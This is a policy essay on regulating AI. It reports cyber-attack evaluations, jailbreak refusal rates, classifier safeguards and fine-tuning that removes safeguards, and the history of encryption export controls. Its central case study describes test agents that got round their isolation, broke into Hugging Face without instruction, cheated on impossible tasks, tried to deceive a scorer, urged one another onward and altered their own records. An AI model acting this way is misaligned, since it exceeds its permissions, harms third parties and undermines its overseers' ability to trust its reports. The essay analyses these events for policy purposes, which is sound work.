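AISI built a test that resembles the 32-step example. It simulates an attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic limited, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

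AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In the simple calculation, reliability per step would have to rise only from about 96% to about 98% to produce that improvement. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed AISI's other simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a regulator had assessed the model by name in April, the result would have been out of date within weeks.

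These tests were easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI also started the model inside the network and explicitly told it to attack. The results therefore show that an agent can complete a long attack on a weak target, but they aren't evidence that it would attack anyone without being told to. AISI concludes only that the April version could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their networks.

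### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one built for internal research that it didn't plan to release. The agents had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways round both restrictions. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data.

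OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July.

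OpenAI also let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents apparently attacked in order to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks, because the practice software didn't contain a flaw that could be used in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI says the search for ready-made solutions was a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they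 could deceive it. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

The investigators inferred these motives from the intermediate text the models produced while working. This text is useful evidence, but it may not show everything that caused the behaviour. In it, agents often described the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. One agent stopped because it lacked permission, then continued when another agent messaged it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop private data from being moved. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

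OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed", though people had directed them to hack practice software. Going from that to attacking a real company is a smaller step than going from booking a flight to attacking an airline, so the incident provides little evidence about how often agents would attack real companies during office work.

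The independent investigation had limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### Whether to regulate the model or the system around it

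Someone who agrees with Howard can accept all of this and say it proves his point. The model that drove the attack could not have harmed anyone if OpenAI had run it without tools. The danger came from the tools, the opening to the internet, the permissions and the lack of supervision, which all belong to the system around the model. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. On this view, a regulator should set rules for what agents may access, when they need a person's approval and who monitors them.

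OpenAI's findings support the view that the system around a model makes a difference. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise the infrastructure around it, and found that the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. It had not applied those protections in July. It had also left off its monitoring of the models' intermediate text, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safe, and it calculated these figures with hindsight, but even a much smaller reduction would still suggest that the system matters.

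But the model makes a difference too, as several comparisons that changed one part and kept others the same suggest.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: a simple loop or Anthropic's Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | No clear difference in time horizon (METR) |
| Version of Claude Mythos Preview | The 32-step simulated attack | 3 of 10 attempts completed, then 6 of 10 (AISI) |
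| Model | METR's simple scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model tested (METR) |
| Instructions and surrounding software | The test of compromising infrastructure | Tendency could drop more than 100-fold (OpenAI) |

An agent's ability seems to come mostly from the model, while the surrounding system strongly influences whether the agent uses that ability to do harm. The model also influences this, since the cheating rate differed between models in the same scaffold. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect that rate.

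OpenAI also traced some of the July behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and looked for hidden files, and the training then rewarded this. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in the hacking test. A regulator who inspected only the finished system could require better security controls but would not learn why the model kept trying to get around them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs, which would require deep access to the developer.

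The July attack also exposes a problem with rules that apply only when a company puts a product on the market. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of its internal model, which had no customers and which it didn't intend to release. The harm occurred while OpenAI was testing what its models could do. Howard would require people to disclose when they connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, but OpenAI never meant to connect these agents to Hugging Face. A rule about systems could cover the case if it defined deployment as running a model with tools for any purpose, including research. But developers train and test models by running them with tools, so such a rule would also govern much of AI development, which Howard wanted the law to leave alone.

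Another problem is that scaffolds are easy to build. A programmer with access to a capable model can make a useful agent with a short program. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the agent take an action, look at the result and repeat. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with two that AI companies had developed for programmers. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples of the results, which is about what chance would give, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. METR's researcher notes that these tests ran without human help, while people mostly use the commercial products interactively. Scaffolds may also matter more for some tasks, since AISI expects stronger ones to do better than its own simple one.

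Licensing scaffolds would therefore be futile. Rules for systems can work where an identifiable organisation runs the agent and has something to lose, such as a bank, a hospital or an AI company. They can do little about a stranger who runs a capable model in a home-made loop of code, and who won't add an approval step just because the law requires one. The remaining controls on that person are the target's security and whatever restricts access to the model. AISI emphasises the target's security and recommends regular updates, access controls and thorough logs, which would also help against human attackers.

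In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) tries to distinguish tools from other AI systems by what they can do. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he uses "Tool AI" for systems that avoid the combination and stay under human control. A product can fail to meet this definition, whereas Howard's comparison with a pen gave no criterion for what counts as a tool. But a scaffold supplies part of an agent's autonomy. A developer could release a general and intelligent model as a tool, and a customer could make it far more autonomous the same day. A workable version of Aguirre's test would have to measure what the model can do in a well-designed scaffold, not only in the one its developer supplies. AISI and METR already test models roughly that way.

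So regulating systems doesn't replace regulating models. The evidence from agents more directly supports narrow duties, such as testing models in scaffolds before and after release, and supervising them during internal tests as closely as in public use. It doesn't show that training a model should require a licence.

### Responsibility when nobody intended the harm

Howard's main rule, that whoever misuses a tool should be liable, doesn't help with the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody misused the tool. OpenAI's staff didn't ask for the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Laws against hacking mostly target people who break in on purpose, so they fit this case badly. Blaming the agents wouldn't help the victim either, since they have no money to pay damages or fines.

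The law of negligence fits better, because someone can be negligent by failing to take reasonable care, even without bad intentions. OpenAI chose the test and ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products had. It wrote that as early as late May an internal team had seen an agent using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the significance of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs. A court might not find negligence, but it could judge one company's conduct by familiar legal standards.

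Most future cases will probably involve more than one company. For example, a small firm might download an open-weight model, put it in a free scaffold and ask it to reduce the firm's computing bill. The agent might then break into another company's servers and run the firm's programs there. The scaffold's author wrote a harmless loop, and the model's developer has never heard of the firm. All three could say with some truth that they didn't intend the break-in and couldn't have predicted it in detail.

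An employer in many countries has to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A similar rule for agents would make the firm using the agent pay. One advantage is that this firm chose the task and the permissions and was the only party able to watch the agent work. The rule would also encourage firms to set spending limits and require approvals. But an employer can interview applicants and call their previous managers, while a small firm has little chance of discovering that a model tends to cheat when a task is impossible. The model's developer can test for this thousands of times.

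Aguirre would put strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. He would exempt developers of more limited systems, to encourage companies to build them. This avoids having to prove what a developer should have foreseen, but the developer in the example would have to pay for harm caused by permissions it didn't set and couldn't see. Dividing responsibility according to what each party knew and controlled seems fairer. The firm would be responsible for giving an unsupervised agent too much access, and the developer for releasing a model without disclosing a dangerous tendency that it had found or would have found with reasonable tests.

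Even that division becomes difficult when agents influence one another. The agent that hesitated in July continued after another agent sent it a message. Both belonged to OpenAI, so it made no difference which was more to blame. If they had belonged to different firms, one firm's agent would have given the instruction and the other's would have carried out the break-in, without anyone at either firm knowing about the exchange. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A court would need trustworthy records of what each agent received and did. Wijk and colleagues found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents in the July incident had altered small parts of the record.

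## Whether harmful ability can be separated from useful ability

Nobody can make a pen that writes letters but not blackmail notes. If a developer can make a model that explains chemistry but won't help anyone make a poison, the model is safer than a pen in that respect, and a law could reasonably require such models. If the developer can't remove the harmful ability without losing the useful one, Howard is right that only a narrow service can be made safe, and a government that wants to prevent misuse would have to control who may use the full model.

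Developers have tried to separate harmful ability from useful ability by training models to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with a second AI system, giving only vetted users the full ability, and removing dangerous material from the training data.

### One flaw, two uses

Software security is a hard case for all of these methods. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its developers didn't intend. A company that wants to repair the mistake and a criminal who wants to use it to break in both have to find it first.

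OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's security model GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, which could produce an unexpectedly large number. If a web page's program then used that number to look up an entry in a list, Chrome could read or overwrite memory outside the list, and an attacker might use this to run his own code. The model also found a second flaw that would help an attacker get further into the browser. OpenAI reported the first flaw to Google, which fixed it, but a criminal with the same model could have found the flaw and kept it secret.

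The steps after a flaw is discovered are easier to classify. Defenders write patches and attackers write exploits, which are programs that use the flaw to break in, though defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and show how serious it is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore classifies requests for ordinary programming as benign, requests to build a chain of exploits as harmful, and requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous.

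### Training a model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by giving it many requests and rewarding it for helping with the harmless ones and for refusing the harmful ones or giving a safe partial answer. They also use other models to search for jailbreaks, then train the model to resist them.

This training has improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of the requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in a similar set of tests, attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra hadn't simply memorised the attacks.

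A refusal rate of 91.5% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may notice them and close the account. OpenAI also tested the model without the public service's other safeguards. Still, no large developer relies on refusal training alone, because attackers can make repeated attempts.

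A more basic limitation is that a model trained to refuse a request usually still has the ability to fulfill it. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login check or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary form and 2.0% with the surrounding filters removed, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. OpenAI also trained a version of Sol to refuse less, for use by approved security researchers. This version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

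OpenAI also taught GPT-5.6-Cyber some specialised skills, so more than its willingness changed. But on one test of developing exploits for V8, the original Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, so it evidently already had much of the ability. Refusal training had made Sol respond differently to harmful and useful requests, but it hadn't separated the abilities they require.

### Screening requests and answers

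A classifier in this setting is a smaller AI system that reads a conversation and estimates how likely a request or answer is to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate is above a threshold, the service blocks the answer or handles the request in some other way.

Anthropic made classifiers the main safeguard for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. They flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a request is flagged, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model instead, initially Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Someone with an innocent question still gets an answer from a capable model rather than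 a refusal.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks, but nobody tried to evade them. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so in a programme that paid for discoveries, and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, AISI made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

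Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get past, which it calls a safety margin. At launch, the classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions on average, but almost every question about biology went to the older model, so the new model was close to useless for biologists.

Within days, a dispute showed how hard it is to separate harmful security work from useful security work. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led to a US government order restricting access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which is what a conscientious programmer would ask.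 Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, blocking the technique in Fable 5 did not keep the demonstration from attackers, who could get it from other models.

Anthropic blocked the technique anyway, with a new classifier that stops it in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

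For biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology, asked internal and external experts to criticise them, generated new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. Interventions on biology questions fell by about 85%. If the new classifier is sound, most of the biology questions that Fable 5 had been passing on since June were harmless by Anthropic's own standards. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still don't, because Anthropic regards those whole fields as dual-use in the research-ethics sense.

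So a better classifier can separate everyday biology from professional biology. Anthropic hasn't claimed that it can separate a vaccine designer from a weapons designer, which would be hard for any classifier, probably for reasons of simple arithmetic.

### A million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones.

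| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Answered | 1 | 989,901 |

Although the classifier is very accurate, fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks are harmful. Legitimate requests are so much more common that even a small percentage of them outnumbers all the harmful ones. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier would have to flag only about 0.01% of legitimate requests, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

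Whether 9,999 mistakes are too many depends on what the provider does with a flagged request. Most users will hardly mind if a slightly weaker model answers instead, but the same classifier is intolerable if the provider closes their accounts or calls the police. It also depends on how much harm a missed request could do, which varies by field. A provider can tolerate one more scam email, but preventing an answer that would help start an epidemic justifies a great deal of inconvenience to users.

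A provider can do better by looking at several requests together. In the example, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 9,999 before the classifier reads it. A flag is 99 times as likely for a harmful request as for a legitimate one, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 101. Suppose the same proportions hold for accounts, and the classifier also flags a second request from the same account. If the two flags are independent evidence, the odds that the account is harmful rise by another factor of 99, to about even.

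But the flags often won't be independent. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, will trigger the classifier repeatedly. After fifty flags, the provider can be confident that the customer works on breaking into computers, but won't know whether the owners have agreed to it.

### What the text leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails also applies to security work. A hospital's security engineer and an extortionist can give a chatbot the same program and ask where its flaws are. A classifier that is given only the text can't distinguish the two requests.

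This limits even an ideal classifier. Suppose 10 of the 100 harmful requests look exactly like 5,000 of the legitimate ones, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the rest. It can stop 90 harmful requests without blocking any legitimate ones. To stop 99, it must block nine of the remaining ten, which means also blocking about 4,500 of the 5,000 legitimate requests that look the same.

In biology too, useful research can involve the same germs and toxins as harmful work. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone who wanted the germ or toxin to cause harm could describe the work as vaccine or drug research, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to do that.

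Providers can look beyond a single request. OpenAI's system card describes tests of conversations about violence and self-harm in which no single message reveals the user's intent, but the conversation as a whole does. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

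These measures help, but they also give a company good reason to read what its customers write, as Volokh warned. Anthropic promises to log all human access to the stored conversations and not to train models on them. A patient attacker can still divide the work between several accounts or providers. The most direct way to learn more about users is to ask who they are before giving them access.

### Full access for vetted users

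Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, which runs with all its classifiers. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers on.

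At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no intervention, and Anthropic says the model performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. This is the best evidence that harmful and useful abilities can be separated when they belong to different subjects. Most people never ask about exploits or viruses, so they lose little when a provider restricts those subjects. The separation fails within the restricted subjects, where Anthropic switched from trying to judge requests by their content to judging the people who sent them.

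OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model with this rating can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, among other things. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version will review code for security and patch it, but refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. Only a small group of testers got the advanced functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse.

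| Version | Who can use it | What happens to a request for advanced security work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Classifiers send it to a weaker model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | The model answers |
| GPT-6 Astra, public version | The general public | The model reviews and patches code but refuses to write exploits |
| GPT-6 Astra, fuller access | A few testers, with approved defenders to follow | The model does more of the work |

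OpenAI lets the public use its models to look for weaknesses in code but not to write exploits, while Anthropic treats the search for vulnerabilities itself as ambiguous and blocks it. OpenAI's policy restricts ordinary programmers less, but a skilled attacker who learns from the model where a flaw is may be able to write the exploit without its help.

OpenAI checks the identities of applicants to Daybreak, has them make legal declarations about their work, restricts what they may use the models for and monitors them. Since September it has also required individual users to log in with a physical security key. The programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general models, and Daybreak Red provides models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

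These checks don't reveal a person's intentions either, but they can help distinguish attackers from legitimate users. Suppose the 5,000 legitimate and 10 harmful requests that look alike each come from a different person. If 4,000 of the legitimate users and only one of the attackers pass the checks, the provider can help four fifths of the legitimate users while giving only one harmful answer. A classifier that judged the text alone and let through the same share of legitimate requests would also let through about eight of the ten harmful ones. These figures are invented, but identity checks will work better than a classifier whenever attackers are less likely to pass them than honest users are. Attackers who have to give their real names also have more reason to fear being caught.

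Risk managers had recommended something like this before either company did it on this scale. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley, lists structured access and staged release among the controls developers should use where appropriate.

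However, vetting also disadvantages some defenders. A large bank can easily prove that it employs security staff, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it much harder to qualify, and a researcher in a country the provider distrusts may find it impossible. Those who don't qualify have to defend their systems with the weaker version. Howard's worry about concentrated power applies here, because two companies decide who gets the best tools for both attack and defence, and Anthropic does so in consultation with the US government.

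OpenAI has reduced the problem a little by letting members pass on the benefits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike may build the models into security products and use them in work for customers. A small business can then get some of the protection without applying for access itself, but OpenAI has to trust those firms to control how their own staff and customers use the models.

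Vetting users doesn't make the model itself safe, either. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with fewer safeguards is riskier even when the user is honest, because it may take harmful actions nobody asked for. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set up a test with very hard or impossible hacking tasks and some tempting targets outside them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, but OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

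Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this design again in September, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. But the design depends on the company keeping sole control of the weights. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would also have those of Mythos 5, and could run them without any classifier.

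### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A thief would gain less from a model that had never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can produce such a model by filtering its training data.

Researchers trained several models from scratch on ordinary and filtered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small for a language model, and processed 550 billion tokens of text. To build the filter, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons, then searched every training document for those terms. Over 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to matter, so they stayed in the filtered data.

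The stricter version of the filter discarded all the rest, 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a shorter final phase, the researchers used a milder version that passed the suspicious documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. This cut the share of documents lost in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, so the extra computation is not a major obstacle.

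The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about background knowledge, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. They didn't test whether the models could help make a weapon. Anyone who always chose the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

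The most important result was that the filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of related text, in up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, had failed after a few hundred steps at most. Those safeguards had probably hidden the knowledge without erasing it, so an attacker only had to uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

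However, a filtered model could still answer correctly when the researchers gave it a passage that contained the answer. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model adds little. In Zhang and colleagues' virology task, everyone received the key paper and models brought no advantage, which is consistent with this reply. But that was one flawed test, and a capable model may also explain a difficult paper or adapt its method to the equipment someone has.

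O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The combination worked better than either method alone, and it stopped the model from using the passages. None of their defences withstood the strongest combined attack. They tried teaching models false biology, but this failed and often made the filtered models better at the test.

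It isn't clear how far the results apply to the leading models. A small model mostly repeats facts, which developers can remove by filtering out the few documents that contain them. A more capable model may work out a missing fact from related, ordinary science. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. It hadn't explicitly trained them for this task, but they beat specialised protein models by using general biological reasoning. Filtering out papers on weapons might not remove an ability like that.

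Harmful and useful abilities are probably even harder to separate in software security. A model learns to find flaws in programs by reading a great deal of code and working out what it does, not from a small, separate set of documents. It learns to write and repair programs the same way. Filtering hacking manuals out of the training data might make the model somewhat worse at known techniques, but to make it unable to find flaws, a developer would probably have to make it bad at programming.

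O'Brien and colleagues found a similar limit in other research. Filtering rude or hateful text out of the training data doesn't reliably make a model resist requests for it, perhaps because insulting someone requires no precise knowledge. They suggest that filtering works for facts that come from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies.

### Updating safeguards and training them away

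A company that hosts its model can change the safeguards at any time, and every user gets the change at once because all requests go through the company's systems. Anthropic had a classifier for the Amazon technique ready less than three weeks after the dispute began, and in August it loosened the biology rules that had proved too strict. A hosted safeguard therefore doesn't have to be perfect on the day of release, as long as the company learns about a failure before it does much damage.

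The developer of an open-weight model can't recall or update the copies that people have downloaded. It also can't vet the people who use those copies or screen their use with its classifiers, so the only safeguards left are those inside the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them.

Removing the usual safeguards takes little computation. The longest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, about 10,000 steps, took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At that rate, the few hundred steps needed to undo the usual safeguards would take less than an hour. Fine-tuning can also remove some safeguards by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned models on harmless text unrelated to biology, a leading safeguard added after the main training quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. A company that adapts an open-weight model for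 its own documents could remove a protection without knowing it.

Filtering makes the attack more expensive, mainly because of the data. Computing time for 10,000 steps is affordable, but the attacker also needs a large collection of good text on the forbidden subject. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and it covers fairly harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. That would deter most amateurs, though not a government. The protection also ends once somebody restores the ability and publishes the model, because everyone else can then download it for free.

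Developers of open-weight models have a promising method for separating harmful from useful ability in biology, but researchers have tested it only on small models. Developers have nothing comparable for software security. If an open-weight model is good enough at programming to find serious vulnerabilities, anyone who downloads it can use it for that, so the developer's only real decision is whether to publish the weights.

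## Whether the spread of models and computing power can be limited

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to limit who has a dangerous model must act before publication, by controlling either the weights or the computers needed to train and run models. Sceptics expect both efforts to fail because digital goods always spread. Their usual example is encryption, which the US government tried for decades to keep from foreigners before giving up. Supporters of controls answer that leading models, unlike encryption software, depend on scarce hardware.

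### The argument from copying

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, small enough for a portable drive. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can send it in about four and a half hours. The copy works as well as the original, and its new owner can pass it on just as easily.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses this "copy problem" for data and algorithms, and includes trained models among the goods that people can easily share. For example, deleting a research paper from a website doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. Governments try to prevent unwanted copying with contracts, intellectual property and criminal law, but these are unreliable, especially across borders. Sastry and colleagues also worry that restrictions on information may mainly hold back people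 who obey the law.

Guarding the weights wouldn't be enough, because other people can train their own models. Researchers have published the basic methods, and Howard expects volunteers to pool their gaming computers if governments restrict data centres. So a government would have to prevent both leaks and independent training, and according to the argument from copying, it can't prevent either.

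### How the United States gave up on controlling encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, which is a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War nearly all its users were military, and the US government classed every encryption product as a munition. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) explain how that policy worked and why it ended. (Whitfield Diffie is one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.)

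In the 1970s, IBM engineers and university researchers made strong encryption methods public. The government tried and failed to gain the kind of legal control over this research that it claimed over atomic energy. The National Security Agency had hoped a committee would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily submit their papers for the agency's opinion. Sastry and colleagues cite the failed attempt to restrict RSA, an early public-key method, as an example of how hard it is to govern an algorithm.

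Officials had much more success with products. To export a munition, a company needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer. Approval could take months, and officials could refuse even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Dual-use goods, in the export-control sense, came under the Commerce Department, whose officials did consider whether foreign suppliers would make the sale instead. Encryption was still classed as a munition long after businesses had come to need it.

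The policy affected Americans too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so it sold the weaker, exportable version to everyone. Diffie and Landau think officials came to use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

Officials also needed a test to separate military from civilian encryption. They tried to separate them by strength, much as a law might separate hunting rifles from artillery by calibre. But a bank that transfers a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as an army's. Under a compromise in 1992, companies got quick approval for products that used approved methods and keys no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed nearly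 5,500 years to break a 56-bit key. Strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak encryption, so customers saw no reason to accept short keys.

Around the same time, the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. It spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in California investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. MIT Press published PGP's source code (the text that programmers write) as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, so anyone could carry the book abroad and turn it back into software. Officials never challenged the implied claim that the US Constitution protected it as a book.

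In 1993 the government proposed a new encryption standard with an 80-bit key and a built-in way for officials to read messages, but hardly anyone adopted it. In 1996 it moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, where dual-use rules applied. The State Department's staff moved too, so people doubted that much would change. By September 1998 companies could freely export 56-bit products, but customers around the world already wanted 128 bits. On 14 January 2000, new rules made key length a minor factor. Companies could export widely sold products after a single review, and programmers who published open-source code online only had to notify the government. Officials kept tighter control over many sales to foreign governments and over products for protecting large communications networks.

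Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the collapse of the controls. The internet created enormous demand for encryption, foreign companies were willing to supply it, and the US military wanted cheap commercial products with good security. Lawsuits over whether code counts as speech added to the pressure. The reason most relevant to AI is open-source software. The controls depended on an identifiable manufacturer making and selling each program, and they failed when loose groups of programmers around the world began to publish code together.

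Even so, Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Encryption is therefore a poor example of a technology that nobody could have controlled. The rules held back its widespread use for decades, which left ordinary people with worse security, and they worked as long as officials could put pressure on a fairly small number of companies.

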